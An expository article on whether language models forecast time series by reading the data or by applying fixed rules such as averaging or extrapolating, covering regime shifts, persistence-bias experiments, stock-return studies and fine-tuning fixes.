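# When reasoning language models predict with averages and straight lines instead of reading the data

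## Averages, trend lines and changes in the data

Time series forecasting means predicting the later values of a sequence from the earlier ones, such as next month's sales from the last two years of sales. Statisticians' methods range from a plain average to large neural networks built for forecasting. In recent years researchers have also used large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The user puts a list of numbers into the prompt (the text the model receives) and asks what comes next.

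A model can make a forecast by working out the pattern in the data or by applying a preset rule such as "take the average" or "continue the line". As long as the process behind the numbers stays the same, both methods give similar forecasts, so a reader who sees only the forecast cannot tell which one the model used. The forecasts differ after a regime shift, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, such as a new average level or a reversed trend.

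### From a list of numbers to a forecast

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The model processes numbers the same way. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, describe the basic forecasting method, which is to write the series as a string of digits with commas between the values and let the model continue the string. Because each continuation is a random draw, they sampled about twenty and took the median at each step as the forecast. The model has no separate forecasting component, so any averaging or line-fitting happens in the same network that generates ordinary text.

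The way digits are split into tokens affects how well a language model forecasts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, split the number 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit could produce an entirely different split. Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits to force one token per digit. They also argued that language models tend to produce simple, repetitive continuations, which suits a series with a repeating season. This tendency would presumably suit a flat average or a straight line as well.

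Most users skip this preparation and simply ask for a forecast. *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025) gives a typical prompt. It describes the values as coming from a normalised series (rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), lists them, and instructs the model to give the next one, using only numbers in a fixed format. A model with no separate reasoning stage must then work out the answer in whatever computation it performs before it writes the first digit.

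A reasoning model does have such a stage, because its developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains that one pass through the network involves a fixed depth of computation, however hard the question is. Written steps let the model record a partial result, base the next step on it, and continue for longer when the input requires it. The paper defines reasoning as a kind of search in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the model has found so far.

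When a model makes a forecast, its reasoning trace might compare the early values with the late ones, test two explanations and choose one. It might also just add up the values and divide to get an average. The presence of a trace is therefore not evidence that the model looked at how the numbers are arranged.

### Three simple forecasts

Call the known values y₁ to yₙ, and let ŷₙ₊ₕ stand for the forecast made h steps after the last of them. The mean forecast is the average of all past values, and it is the same for every future step:

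ŷₙ₊ₕ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

The last-value forecast, which textbooks also list as the "naïve" method, repeats the most recent observation:

ŷₙ₊ₕ = yₙ

*Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014), a set of lecture notes from Duke University, describes the mean forecast and the last-value forecast as two extremes. The mean forecast gives every past value equal weight, while the last-value forecast uses only the latest one. The average of the last m values, where the forecaster chooses m, falls between them.

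Linear extrapolation fits a straight line to the past values and continues it:

ŷₙ₊ₕ = a + b(n + h)

Here b is the slope and a is the height of the line at step 0. The usual way to choose them is least squares: take the pair that makes the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data as small as possible. With t̄ for the average of the step numbers and ȳ for the average of the values, that gives

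b = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)², and a = ȳ − b·t̄

The drift method is cruder than fitting a least-squares line. The University of New Mexico's *The forecasters' toolbox* describes it as extending a line drawn between the first and last observations. Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that a least-squares line passes through the centre of the data and moves little when one more value arrives, whereas the drift line always starts again from the latest value. Below, "the fitted line" means the least-squares line.

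### A jump from 100 to 140

In a series of sixteen values, the first twelve are 100 and the last four are 140. What should a forecaster predict for step 17?

The mean forecast is (12 × 100 + 4 × 140) / 16 = 110, a value the series has never taken and 30 below every value since the change. If the series stays at 140 and the forecaster recomputes the average each time, the forecast rises slowly. After k values of 140 it is 100 + 40k/(12 + k), so it takes twelve values of 140 to get halfway, to 120. At step 30, after seventeen values of 140, the mean forecast is still only about 123.

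The fitted line does better at first. The average step number is 8.5, the slope is 960/340, or about 2.82 per step, and the height at step 0 is 86. The forecast for step 17 is therefore 86 + 2.82 × 17, or about 134. This is close to the actual level of 140, but only because the rising line happens to be passing through that region. The series was flat, jumped once and was flat again. A straight line can't represent a jump, so the least-squares fit spreads the 40-point increase over all sixteen steps and keeps adding 2.82 per step after that, reaching about 171 at step 30. A reader who scored only the forecast for step 17 would probably conclude that the method had picked up the change.

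Refitting the line with every new value helps only partly. If the series stays at 140, the one-step forecast passes 140 at step 19 and rises to about 154 by step 30.

Averaging the last four values gives a forecast of 140 for both step 17 and step 30. This is right if the level has changed for good, and nothing in the data, which is flat before and after the jump, suggests otherwise. But the choice of four relies on knowing how many steps have passed since the jump, which a forecaster in practice does not know. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) benchmarks against a reference forecaster that knows where the change occurred and fits only the data from the current regime. Anyone without that knowledge has to estimate the change point from the same series they are trying to forecast.

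### Shortcuts, and a test for them

A heuristic shortcut is a simple fixed rule that a model applies without checking whether the given data support it, such as averaging a whole list regardless of its order. Data-attentive inference, by contrast, produces an answer that depends on the structure of the given data and changes when that structure changes. Both terms describe behaviour, and neither is a settled technical term.

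In machine learning, "shortcut" usually suggests failure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use the word more narrowly, for correlations in the training data that may not hold later. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) lists other names for the same behaviour, including "superficial correlations" and "Clever Hans effect", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, use "heuristic" in a similar way, for relying on surface cues in word problems,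 such as picking out the sentence about Judy's mother because the question asks about Judy. Taking an average differs from all of these because it is a respectable statistical method, and whether it counts as a shortcut depends on how the model came to use it.

A single answer doesn't show whether a model used the data, so the practical test is to change the data in a way that matters and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) took this idea from software engineering and proposed it for language systems in general. It treats the model as a black box and compares its answers before and after an edit. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the answer. For example, a program that rates the mood of airline reviews should give the same rating if the reviewer flew to a different city. In a directional expectation test, the answer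 should move in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its rating more positive. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to either version, only how the two answers should relate.

For a forecast, an invariance test might change the label on the series from "lamps sold" to "chairs sold", although such edits can change the correct forecast, since lamp sales may be seasonal and chair sales may not. A directional test has to change something that the shortcut ignores, such as the order of the values. Multiplying every value by ten would not work, because the mean forecast and the fitted line both scale up correctly. The table below gives the forecasts for step 17 from three arrangements of the same sixteen numbers.

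| Arrangement | Mean of all | Last value | Fitted line | Mean of last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 100s, then four 140s | 110 | 140 | 134 | 140 |
| Four 140s, then twelve 100s | 110 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| 140 at steps 3, 6, 11 and 14, otherwise 100 | 110 | 100 | 110 | 110 |

A model that answers 110 every time is not using the order of the values. In the scattered arrangement, 110 is a good answer, and the fitted line and the mean of the last four values agree with it, so a test on stable data alone would reveal little. When the jump is reversed, the fitted line also does badly, predicting 86, which is lower than any value in the series.

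A program that always averages the last four values passes this test on all three rows without inspecting the data. The tester can catch it by moving the jump. With fourteen 100s followed by two 140s, the last four values average 120, and the program's forecast is wrong. Each new edit rules out some fixed rules but not others, so evidence that a model bases its forecasts on the data has to come from a range of edits. The tester also has to know how each edit should change the forecast, if at all. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which tests models on physics problems, proves symbolically that each edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Forecasters working with real data have no guarantee quite as firm, but experimenters who generate the series themselves know what process produced it and when it changed.

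### When the simple rule is the right one

The average can still be a good forecast. Suppose a series has a constant true level of 100, and each value departs from it by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400). No method can predict the noise in the next value, so the lowest possible expected squared error is 400. Any error in estimating the level adds to that minimum.

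The mean of sixteen values adds 400/16 to the noise variance of 400, giving an expected squared error of 425. (The University of New Mexico slides give the general form as the noise variance times 1 + 1/n.) The mean of the last four values adds 400/4, giving 500. The fitted line's error is 510 because it must also estimate a slope, even though the true slope is zero. The effect of a small error in that slope grows with distance, so by step 30 the line's expected squared error is about 969, while the mean's is still 425. The last-value forecast has an error of 800 because it uses one noisy number as its estimate of the level. Statisticians say the mean forecast has low variance because it changes little from one noisy sample to the next. This is desirable when the process is stable, since methods that respond quickly to a change also respond to noise.

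Nau notes that repeating the last value may instead be the best available forecast when each value is the previous one plus a random step, as is roughly true of asset prices. The textbook chapter *Some simple forecasting methods* says more generally that one of these simple rules will sometimes beat any more elaborate method.

The mistake, then, is using the rule without checking it against the data, and the check can be simple. Suppose the series with the jump is noisy, with the first twelve values averaging 100 and the last four averaging 140. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 20 × √(1/12 + 1/4), or about 11.5. The gap of 40 is about three and a half times that, which is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for the fact that the forecaster chose where to split the series after seeing it. If the standard deviation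 is 60, the standard error is about 35, and the same gap is unremarkable. A forecaster who made this comparison and then predicted 110, the average of all sixteen values, would have a good case in the noisier series but a poor one in the quieter series.

### Three failures behind a wrong forecast

When a model does miss a change, it may be for one of three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

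The model may not have read the data, meaning that the order or even the values had no effect on its answer. A model that returns 110 for every arrangement in the table has not used the order, so a clearer jump in the data would not help.

Or it may have read the data and given them the wrong weight. Exponential smoothing, a standard method that Nau also describes, makes the idea of weight precise. After each observation the forecaster computes the error, meaning the actual value minus the forecast, and then sets

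new forecast = old forecast + α × error

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Nau interprets α as the share of the error that the forecaster puts down to a lasting change in level; the rest counts as a one-off. At α = 0 the forecast never moves, and at α = 1 it equals the last value. If the forecast stands at 100 when the jump comes, then after four values of 140 a forecaster with α = 0.1 predicts about 114 and one with α = 0.5 predicts 137.5. Both have used every number. The cautious one has simply treated most of the change as temporary. Weight can err in the other direction too, and the 171 from the fitted line is a case of it: the recent values count as evidence of a climb that will go on. A model with this failure passes a crude version of the test, because its answer moves. It moves by the wrong amount.

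The remaining possibility is that the model notices a possible change and discards it. It might write in its trace that the last four values are higher, call them outliers, and go back to the overall average. That would be defensible in the noisy series, which has a standard deviation of 60, but it is an odd mistake in the noiseless one, because the model has already written down the information it needs for the right answer.

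A model that doesn't read the order of the data and one that discards the change can both forecast 110, so the forecast alone can't distinguish them. The trace might, if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on to reach the answer. There is good reason to doubt that it is. Nwadike and colleagues discuss the objection that a trace can be a justification composed after the fact, and they cite work in which models kept their answers even when experimenters garbled the written steps. They respond by treating faithfulness as something to measure, using the same kind of test as before on the trace instead of the data. The experimenter changes a step that should affect the result and checks whether the result changes. For example, if a trace gives the recent level as 140, the experimenter can change it to 160 and let the model continue. If the forecast stays the same, the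 model probably didn't rely on that line.

### Size, capability and style

It is easy to misjudge which models make which mistakes, because three properties of a model tend to increase together.

Model size is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. General capability is how well a model does across a broad range of tasks, and researchers usually measure it with a combined score on many benchmarks. Larger models tend to score higher, but training data and methods also matter, so two models of the same size can have very different scores. Neither size nor benchmark scores are enough to tell how a model will handle a list of sixteen numbers.

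A model's reasoning style is how its traces usually proceed, including whether they inspect the data, try alternatives, or check a result before giving it. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) distinguishes two common styles. In the first, which it calls "linear thinking" (unrelated to straight lines through data), the trace moves from step to step without looking back. In the second, the trace backtracks to earlier decisions and revises them. The same model can produce either, and an opening word such as "To" or "Okay" can be enough to determine which, so style can vary while model size stays fixed.

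A trace's style does not guarantee a good forecast either. A forward-only trace that begins by comparing the first twelve values with the last four will reach 140 in two lines, while a backtracking trace can recheck its addition five times and still answer 110. If a large model whose traces compare early and late values beats a small one whose traces go straight to the average, the result does not show whether model size or the form of the traces was responsible. To find out, an experimenter would have to keep the model and change the form of its traces, or train models of several sizes on traces of the same form.

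## Forecasting a random series and stock returns

To judge how much weight a forecaster gives to recent values, experimenters need a series whose best forecast they can calculate. A common choice is the first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1):

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Each value is the sum of a constant μ, a share ρ of the previous value, and random noise εₜ. The share ρ is the persistence. If it is at least 0 and below 1, the series keeps returning to a long-run average m = μ/(1 − ρ), and ρ is the part of any deviation from that average that carries over to the next step. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error, h steps ahead, is

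x̂ₜ₊ₕ = m + ρʰ(xₜ − m)

Suppose the average is 0, the persistence is 0.3 and the last value is 20. The best forecast for the next step is 0.3 × 20 = 6, and for the step after that it is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. A forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.7 predicts 14 and then 9.8. This forecaster over-extrapolates, treating most of the deviation as lasting when most of it is temporary.

The mean forecast is correct when ρ is 0, and the last-value forecast is correct when ρ is 1. For any ρ in between, a forecaster has to estimate it from the order of the earlier values. With forty values and a true ρ of 0.3, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 and tends to be slightly too low, so sampling error can't explain a forecaster who regularly predicts as if ρ were 0.7.

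Over-extrapolation can produce larger errors than ignoring the last value. With noise of standard deviation 20, the best one-step forecast in the example has an expected squared error of 400. The mean forecast has about 440, the forecaster who perceives 0.7 has about 470, and the last-value forecast has about 615.

### Perceived persistence

In a 2023 study, Afrouzi and colleagues showed people a graph of 40 past values of a random series and asked for forecasts over 40 further rounds. People forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was, and they overestimated its persistence most when the true persistence was low. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, reran the experiment with language models instead of people.

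The researchers set the average to 0 and the noise to 20, as in the human study, and generated 100 series at each of six persistence values from 0 to 1. They showed the model a chart of the first 40 values, told it that the values came from a "stable random process", and asked it to forecast the next two. They then revealed one more value and asked again, for five rounds in all, sending the whole conversation back to the model each time.

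To find the persistence that a model's forecasts implied, they fitted a line relating each forecast to the last value the model had seen:

forecast s steps ahead = c + ρ̂ˢ × last value

The number ρ̂ is the perceived persistence. A model that answers 14 after a value of 20 and 7 after a value of 10 has a perceived persistence of 0.7, regardless of how it computed those answers.

The one-step forecasts of the three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) implied a persistence close to the true one at all six values tested. The three models that the paper classes as smaller (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) over-extrapolated as people do, most when persistence was low. All six predate current reasoning models, so the larger ones achieved this accuracy without being trained to reason before answering. The link with size is less certain than the paper's grouping implies,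 because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

In a second experiment the models also forecast five steps ahead, and the larger ones over-extrapolated here too. Part of this may come from how persistence is measured. At a true persistence of 0.4, the correct weight on the last value five steps ahead is 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. A model that uses 0.1 instead is off by less than 2 points after a value of 20, but its perceived persistence is 0.63, because the calculation takes the fifth root of the weight.

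In the third experiment, the prompt also stated the AR(1) equation and said that ρ was a fixed number between 0 and 1. The larger models' one-step forecasts became more biased, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues had found that the same information made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest information overload as the cause. When ρ is near 0, some of the bias may also come from reasonable estimation. If a forecaster knows that ρ can't be negative and the data show no persistence, a sensible estimate is a little above 0, perhaps 0.1 with 40 values. This would not explain a bias at 0.4 or 0.6.

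### Forecast errors and forecast revisions

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, ran the same kind of experiment on Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that anyone can download and modify. They gave it the last 40 values of the series as text and asked it to predict the next two changes.

Their measure needs two forecasts of the same value. At step t − 1 the model forecasts step t + 1, two steps ahead. At step t, having seen one more value, it forecasts step t + 1 again. The difference between the new forecast and the old one is the revision. Once step t + 1 arrives, the actual value minus the newer forecast is the error. The researchers then fit

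error = a + b × revision

Suppose the series in the earlier example stands at 0, and the forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.7 expects it to stay there. If the next value is 20, the forecast for the value after that rises from 0 to 14, a revision of +14. That value will on average be 6, so the average error is −8. A drop to −20 would give a revision of −14 and an average error of +8. Errors with the opposite sign to the revisions make b negative, so a negative b indicates overreaction, meaning the forecast moved further than the new value warranted. A forecaster who used the correct persistence would revise by 6 and have an average error of 0, so b would be 0. One who revised too little would get a positive b.

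The table gives b for Qwen3-32B under four conditions. The bottom row, calculated for comparison, gives b = −(1 − ρ)/2 for a forecaster who always repeats the last value.

| Condition | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.456 | −0.448 | −0.365 | −0.362 | −0.315 | −0.260 |
| "Rational investor" prompt | −0.472 | −0.460 | −0.391 | −0.382 | −0.311 | −0.255 |
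| Warning about extrapolation | −0.438 | −0.344 | −0.286 | −0.224 | −0.155 | −0.150 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.073 | −0.059 | −0.068 | −0.045 | −0.003 | −0.027 |
| Repeating the last value | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

With the plain prompt, b was negative at every level of persistence and furthest from zero when persistence was low, as in the human data. Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor changed almost nothing. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped more, especially at high persistence, but every coefficient stayed clearly negative.

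Random noise in the newer forecast pushes the coefficient b below zero, which weakens it as evidence. This happens because the revision adds the newer forecast and the error subtracts it. A forecaster who ignored the data and named two random numbers with the same spread each round would get a b of −0.5, however persistent the series was.

Qwen3-32B's one-step forecasts varied about as much as the data. At persistence 0 the right forecast is always 0, but the model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, against 20 for the data. The figures were 21.3 against 21.8 at persistence 0.4, and 34.5 against 33.3 at 0.8. Forecasts that mostly repeat the last value would show this pattern. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because at persistence 1 it is the best forecast and would score 0, while the model scored −0.260. Continuing part of the latest rise or fall would produce a negative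 score there, and so would erratic answers.

The wording of the question may have encouraged models to repeat the last value. Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the last value because they reasoned that people looking at a graph start from the last point. In a series with no persistence, the expected value after a 20 is 0, so the right answer is −20. A small answer might look cautious, but it in effect predicts another value near 20.

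It's also unclear whether this result is evidence about a reasoning model. Qwen3-32B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, and the researchers don't report which setting they used. The result therefore can't show that written reasoning failed to prevent overreaction.

### Retraining the model

Since prompts had not removed the bias, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model. They generated 128 new series at each of the six persistence values, which gave about 30,000 training examples. Each example paired a list of values with the forecast that someone who knew the process would make. Using these forecasts instead of the actual next values kept random noise out of the training targets.

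They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. If W₀ is one of the large tables of numbers inside the network and x is its input, the original output is W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

A and B are much smaller tables, together usually less than 1% of the model, and training adjusts only these. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before, and training changes it only as much as the examples require. The whole procedure cost a few hundred dollars.

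On series held out from training, none of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero. The spread of the one-step forecasts is stronger evidence that the model had learned to tell the processes apart. The forecasts had a standard deviation of 4.0 at persistence 0, 9.5 at 0.4 and 25.9 at 0.8, compared with 0, 8.7 and 26.7 for correct forecasts. The prompt supplied only the numbers, so the model had to infer the difference from them, which it had shown little sign of doing before.

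Fine-tuning corrected the forecasts two steps ahead less completely. At persistence 0, the fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 12.1, although the right answer was still always 0. The training and test series also had the same average, noise level and six persistence values. Testing the model on series with a different average or noise level would show whether it had learned to estimate persistence in general.

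Another fine-tuning experiment had a weaker result. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, gave models a prior expectation of 3% growth and two pieces of news, one about the person's own income or firm and one about the national economy. They tested whether the weights the models put on the prior and the news added up to one, as their model of rational updating requires. LoRA fine-tuning made the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct vary less, but the weights still did not add up to one. The task differs enough from the AR(1) experiment that the two results don't conflict, but together they suggest that success with LoRA on one forecasting problem does not reliably predict success on another.

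### Stock returns

Stock returns are a harder test because nobody knows the true process. Over short periods, though, individual stocks tend to reverse slightly, so a good week is more often followed by a weaker one. A forecaster who expects last week's winners to do well again will therefore be wrong more often than right.

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) took 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected return over the coming week. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for the ten stocks, without names or dates, and asked for the same ranking. They regressed the model's ranking on the stocks' rankings by return in each of those weeks. The most recent week had a weight of 0.91 and the week before had 0.07, and the twelve weeks together explained 84% of the variation. For the human contestants,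 the most recent week had a weight of 0.30 and past rankings explained 10% of the variation, though people also had news and other information. When they ran the regression on the stocks' actual rankings for the coming week, the most recent week had a weight of −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o came close to ranking the stocks by their returns from the week before, which is another form of the last-value forecast. The pattern was much the same on data from after the model's training period, so memory of later prices does not explain it. The word "return" does not explain it either, because relabelling the same numbers as changes in company cash flows left the weights almost unchanged. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) also finds stronger extrapolation in models than in people, with a coefficient of 0.88 for a language model and 0.60 for human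 investors.

Gao and colleagues found the same tendency in Qwen3-32B, using monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500 index from 2016 to 2024. When a stock's latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was about 3.9 points higher, but the actual return for that month was about 0.5 points lower. They fine-tuned the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, this time with the actual next return as the target because the correct forecast is unknown. After fine-tuning, a latest return 10 points higher lowered the model's forecast by 1.2 points on the 2016–2024 data.

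That is the right direction, and the fine-tuned model's forecasts had a small positive relation to actual returns, whereas its earlier forecasts had a negative one. But the model now expected a larger reversal than the data showed. Its forecasts also averaged 2.9% a month, while actual returns averaged 1.1%. Before fine-tuning, its average forecast had been right.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could judge its own uncertainty. They gave it up to ten years of monthly returns for a stock and asked for an expected return, a low figure that the outcome had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The range between the low and high figures should contain 80% of outcomes, but it contained 69.3%. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the supplied history would have contained 78.0%. Most of the misses were above the range, with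 19.3% of outcomes exceeding the high figure. An earlier draft of the paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), reported 76.9% on a larger sample of 10,000 cases, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Both results are much closer to 80% than that of company finance chiefs in an older survey, whose 80% ranges for the market contained the outcome 36% of the time.

GPT-4o's expected returns were also too high, averaging 2.0% a month against 1.38% in the history it was given. They rose with the historical average, so the model was using the data, but it was not just reporting the mean.

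The chart format also changed the forecasts. GPT-4o saw the same twelve months either as a line of prices or as bars showing each month's return. The two charts carry the same information, so this is an invariance test of the kind described earlier, and GPT-4o failed it. Its forecasts were 1.76 percentage points a month higher with return bars than with price lines, which put them above the historical average instead of below it. Asking for a future price instead of a future return made little difference. People in an earlier experiment had lower expectations after seeing return bars, so here the model was not copying a human bias.

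### What prompts could and could not change

Chen and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4o from extrapolating by changing the prompt. They used a single series, monthly S&P 500 returns, and asked whether the market would rise, fall or stay flat over the next six months. They scored these answers as 1, −1 and 0 and measured how much weight the forecasts put on the latest month's return. With the plain prompt the weight was 9.17, although none of the past twelve months' returns significantly predicted the actual six-month return.

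Adding "Think step by step" left the weight at 9.06. Telling the model to choose an appropriate statistical model lowered it to 7.61, and telling it to avoid human biases raised it to 9.65. Summarising a well-known finance paper on extrapolation and asking the model to consider whether the recent pattern would persist or reverse worked best, lowering the weight by about a third, to 6.21.

The role prompt about a rational investor made Qwen3-32B extrapolate slightly more from stock returns, raising the weight on the latest month from 0.394 to 0.430, while the explicit warning reduced it to 0.234. Bini and colleagues report a small benefit from a similar role, which raised the rate of rational answers to questions about beliefs by 3.3% across twelve models. However, they used short psychology questions rather than forecasts from a series.

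General appeals to rationality don't correct the bias, but instructions that name the particular error partly correct it. None of these prompts told the model to do the obvious calculation, which is to measure how closely each value follows the one before it and use that number in the forecast. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than that of Gao and colleagues, who hold that the bias is stored in the parameters and that prompts can't correct it.

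Chen and colleagues also repeated the market question with two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o1-preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The weight on the latest month was 8.94 for o1-preview and 12.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, similar to GPT-4o's 9.17. Training these two early models to reason evidently did not remove the extrapolation.

### A fixed rule or a wrong estimate?

Over-extrapolation could come from a heuristic that always gives the latest value the same large weight, or from overestimating how persistent the series is.

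Researchers often note that models, like people, overreact most when persistence is low, but this pattern does not show whether a forecaster is reading the data. A forecaster who ignores the data and always assumes a persistence of 0.7 overestimates it by 0.1 when the true value is 0.6 and by 0.7 when the true value is 0. A forecaster who reads the data but always estimates a persistence halfway between the true value and 1 also overestimates more at the low end, by 0.2 when the true value is 0.6 and by 0.5 when it is 0.

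If a model is making a biased estimate of persistence, the weight it puts on the last value starts too high but still rises with the true persistence, whereas under a fixed rule the weight stays flat. By this standard, the larger models in the one-step experiment of Bini and colleagues were reading the data, because their perceived persistence rose almost one for one with the true persistence.

GPT-4o seems much more to be following a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues simulated twelve months of market returns with persistence ranging from −0.9, where high and low months alternate, to 0.9, where they come in long runs. They kept the average and spread the same and asked GPT-4o for the six-month outlook. An unusually good last month implies slightly lower total returns over the next six months at −0.9 and much higher ones at 0.9. GPT-4o gave the last month a weight of 5.9 at −0.9, 6.4 at 0 and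 6.6 at 0.9. Twelve values are too few to tell a persistence of 0 from 0.3, but they are enough to show that a series alternates.

GPT-4o's explanations of its market forecasts fit this reading, as they mostly cite recent positive returns and upward momentum. The researchers requested these explanations along with the forecasts and then had a model summarise them, so the summarised explanations are weaker evidence than the weights.

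The weights come from a coarse three-way answer about a market, which may reflect assumptions about how markets behave. A cleaner test would use unlabelled numbers and shuffle all but the last one. Shuffling keeps the average, the spread and the final value, but removes the persistence. If the original series has a persistence of 0.8, an average near 0 and a last value of 20, the forecast should fall from about 16 to about 0. A model with a fixed rule would give the same forecast both times, while one that overestimates persistence would lower its forecast by too little. Giving the model 400 values instead of 40 would also help distinguish the two, since more data should improve a poor estimate but would not change a fixed rule.

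Such a test should also include series with no pattern to find. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) does this in a related problem, where AI agents look for a variable that predicts simulated returns. In 110 of the 350 samples, no such variable exists. In the rest, the true predictor has a known persistence of 0.5 or 0.95 and is mixed in with unrelated candidates. Qwen3-32B would be convenient to test on the shuffled series, because an experimenter can switch its thinking stage on and off without changing the parameters or the numbers.

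## A sudden jump in the average

In the AR(1) series, deviations from the average faded, and the forecaster had to judge how quickly. When the average jumps to a new level and stays there, the values from before the jump become misleading, so the forecaster has to stop relying on them.

A series of independent values with a standard deviation of 1 has an average of 2 for the first 50 values and −2 from the 51st onwards. How soon should a forecast reach −2?

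### Forgetting at a fixed rate

One way to let go of old evidence is to shrink its weight at every step. The latest value gets a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the forecast is the discounted average:

ŷₙ₊₁ = (yₙ + γyₙ₋₁ + γ²yₙ₋₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹y₁) / (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

The formula gives the mean forecast at γ = 1 and the last-value forecast at γ = 0. As the series gets longer, the denominator approaches 1/(1 − γ) and the formula approaches exponential smoothing with α = 1 − γ.

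After k values from the new regime, the old values carry about γᵏ of the total weight. With five new values and γ = 0.9, that share is about 0.59, and the forecast is 0.36 on average. With γ = 0.5, the share is about 0.03, and the forecast is −1.88 on average. The plain mean is still (50 × 2 − 5 × 2)/55 ≈ 1.64.

Fast forgetting makes the forecast noisier. The variance of a weighted average of independent values is the variance of one value times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. In a long series the squared weights add up to 1/(1 − γ²) and the weights to 1/(1 − γ), so

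variance of the forecast = variance of one value × (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

This noise persists however long the series stays stable. At γ = 0.9 the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.23, the same as a plain mean of 19 values. At γ = 0.5 it is 0.58, the same as a mean of three.

| Forecaster | Forecast after 5 new values | Its noise | Forecast after 20 new values | Its noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
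| γ = 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −1.52 | 0.23 |
| γ = 0.5 | −1.88 | 0.58 | −2.00 | 0.58 |
| Mean since the change | −2.00 | 0.45 | −2.00 | 0.22 |

The forecaster with γ = 0.5 is far more accurate just after the jump. But from about the twentieth new value, the forecaster with γ = 0.9 has the smaller expected squared error, because by then noise adds more to the error than the remaining weight on old values does.

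The bottom row shows a forecaster who has found the change and dropped the data before it. The change is not hard to find in this series, because a value of −2 lies four standard deviations below the old average, and a stable process would produce one that low about three times in 100,000. One or two new values are enough to justify restarting the average. The forecaster can then average all the values since the change without discounting the older ones.

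A fixed discount factor is still a heuristic shortcut because it gives old values the same weight whether or not anything has changed. A model that recovers quickly from a jump may have detected the jump, or it may always discount old values that quickly.

### Discount factors fitted to language models

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, ran this experiment with the same fall from 2 to −2 after 50 of 100 observations. They also used a six-sided die whose favoured face changes at the same point. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. Base models are trained only to continue text, while instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests. At each step they gave the model all the outcomes so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next outcome.

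They compared these probabilities with those of a discounted Bayesian filter, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the average. Before each observation, the filter flattens its probabilities by raising them to the power γ. After the observation, it updates them by Bayes' rule. When the average falls from 2 to −2, this gives the discounted average above, apart from the influence of the starting probabilities. The researchers then looked for the γ that brought the filter closest to the model over all 100 steps.

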